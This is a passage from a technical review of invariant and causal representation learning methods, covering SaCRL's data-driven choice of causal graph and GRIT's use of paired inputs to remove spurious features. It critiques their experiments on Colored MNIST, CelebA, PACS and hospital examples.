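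In the simulations of mixed shift, a stable feature agrees with the label 80% of the time. In the hardest version, a spurious feature agrees with the label 99.9% and 90% of the time in training but 20% and 0.1% at test, and the variance of the noise in the features rises from 0.1 and 0.2 to 2.0 and 2.5. Also using the weights in the penalty raised worst-group accuracy by almost eight points in this version and by 5.5 and 3.2 points in two easier versions, averaged over three runs. A later comparison on the hardest version used new data for each of five runs. The method's accuracy in the worst environment averaged 42%, with a standard deviation of 22 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

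On real data, worst-case accuracy was 73.6% on CelebA and 81.3% on census records. The closest earlier method reached 72.8% and 81.1%, and both gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. In a separate comparison on CelebA, V-REx did much worse, with 60.1% against 73.9%.

### Letting the data choose the invariance

Wang and Veitch's three causal graphs each imply that a different distribution should stay equal across environments. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to find out from the data which of these equalities to enforce. For a representation Φ, their method (SaCRL) measures three violations:

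V₁: dependence between Φ(X) and the environment, given Y

V₂: dependence between Y and the environment, given Φ(X)

V₃: dependence between Φ(X) and the environment

The penalty, −(1/β) · log Σ e^(−βV), is a soft minimum of the three violations V. Early in training, β is small and all three violations affect the penalty. As β grows, the penalty depends increasingly on the smallest one.

Instead of requiring the graph to be known, Behnam and Wang assume that one of the three graphs is correct, that the environments differ enough to test all three equalities, and that no equality holds by coincidence. The last assumption excludes the earlier example of the blood test and the portable scanner, where V₂ is zero for the two features together by coincidence. On that example, the method would select the wrong graph and keep the scanner.

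SaCRL identified the correct graph at least 95% of the time with 5,000 synthetic examples from three environments, but with 500 examples it identified the anticausal graph in 68% of runs. In a test with 2,000 examples from another of the graphs, accuracy rose from 71.5% with two environments to 89% with three. On data simulated from published networks of diseases, patient monitoring and cell signaling, SaCRL was right in 75% to 95% of runs.

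The results on Colored MNIST are less convincing. SaCRL had the highest test accuracy, 45.2%, compared with 27.2% for ERM and 21.3% for IRM, but guessing would give 50%. IRM had done much better with its original settings. Behnam and Wang count the run as a success at identifying the graph, because SaCRL chose the anticausal one 92% of the time. But the digit's shape, which is the stable feature, satisfies all three equalities here, so it can't show which graph is correct. Color also satisfies one of them, because half the digits are red in both training environments. Once the penalty depends only on the smallest violation, a predictor based on color has no penalty and a lower training risk than one based on shape.

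On three photo datasets, SaCRL beat the best alternative by 2.1 to 4.2 points, using fixed features from a pretrained network. When Behnam and Wang trained the whole network on one of the tasks, SaCRL scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. They chose the penalty weight by test accuracy throughout. On PACS, the selected graph changed with the held-out picture type, even though the way people made and labeled the pictures did not. A statistical test rejected all three equalities in every case, so Behnam and Wang describe the selected graph as the closest one, not the true one.

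### Pairs that show what to ignore

*GRIT* gets the missing knowledge from pairs of inputs that share everything relevant to the label, such as the same bird in front of two backgrounds. It subtracts one input's features, taken from a pretrained network, from the other's and finds the directions in which these differences vary most. It then removes those directions from all the data before training a predictor.

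In the hospital example, a pair could be two records of the same patient, with one blood sample measured by two laboratories. Suppose the differences between paired records have variance 9 in the marker and variance 1 in the slightly noisy dose. Removing one direction then eliminates the marker and leaves the dose intact. A more common approach penalizes the squared difference between the two predictions. With weights a on the dose and b on the marker, this penalty is λ(a² + 9b²) on average, so it also discourages using the dose. If the dose has variance 10 and a true slope of 1, a penalty with λ = 10 halves its weight even in a model without the marker.

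The method never compares labels or risks between environments, so unequal label noise or a different mix of patients does not cause it to reject a stable feature. It assumes that the remaining features have the same relation to the label everywhere, and that the pairs cover every kind of variation to be ignored. Pairs from two laboratories, for example, cannot be used to identify the effects of a change of scanner. *GRIT*'s error bound worsens as the noise in the pairs grows relative to the weakest unwanted variation, and the extra error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs.

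In the experiments, the projection improved the average accuracy of all eight training methods on versions of Colored MNIST and of a bird dataset. It did better than penalizing differences between predictions in 15 of 16 comparisons. On pictures of cars with two spurious features, the background and a nearby object, using both kinds of pairs gave higher worst-group accuracy than using either kind alone.

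### What the training data can reveal

Behnam and Wang propose checking, before training, whether P(X), P(X given Y) and P(Y given X) differ between environments by more than they would if the environment labels were shuffled. If one of these distributions is the same in every training environment, the data can't test the equality that depends on its variation, so they drop the corresponding graph from the candidates.

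In the exposure example, exposure and the blood test have exactly the same joint distribution with illness at the first hospital, so no method could tell the cause from the effect using that hospital's data alone. Comparing it with the second hospital distinguishes them, because the probability of illness given exposure stays the same across the two hospitals, while for the test, the probability of a positive result given illness stays the same.

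But this works only because the laboratory did not change. Suppose the second hospital's laboratory requires a higher reading before it reports a positive result, so the test is positive for 67% of ill patients and 11% of healthy ones. At each hospital, the test and illness then have the same joint distribution as exposure and illness. Any method that is given only one of these features, without being told which one it is, must treat them the same way.

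At a third hospital, 25% of the patients are ill and the laboratory uses the original threshold. An exposed patient there still has an 80% probability of illness, but a patient with a positive test has only a 57% probability. To choose between these numbers, someone has to know that exposure came before the illness and the test came after it, and which threshold the laboratory uses.
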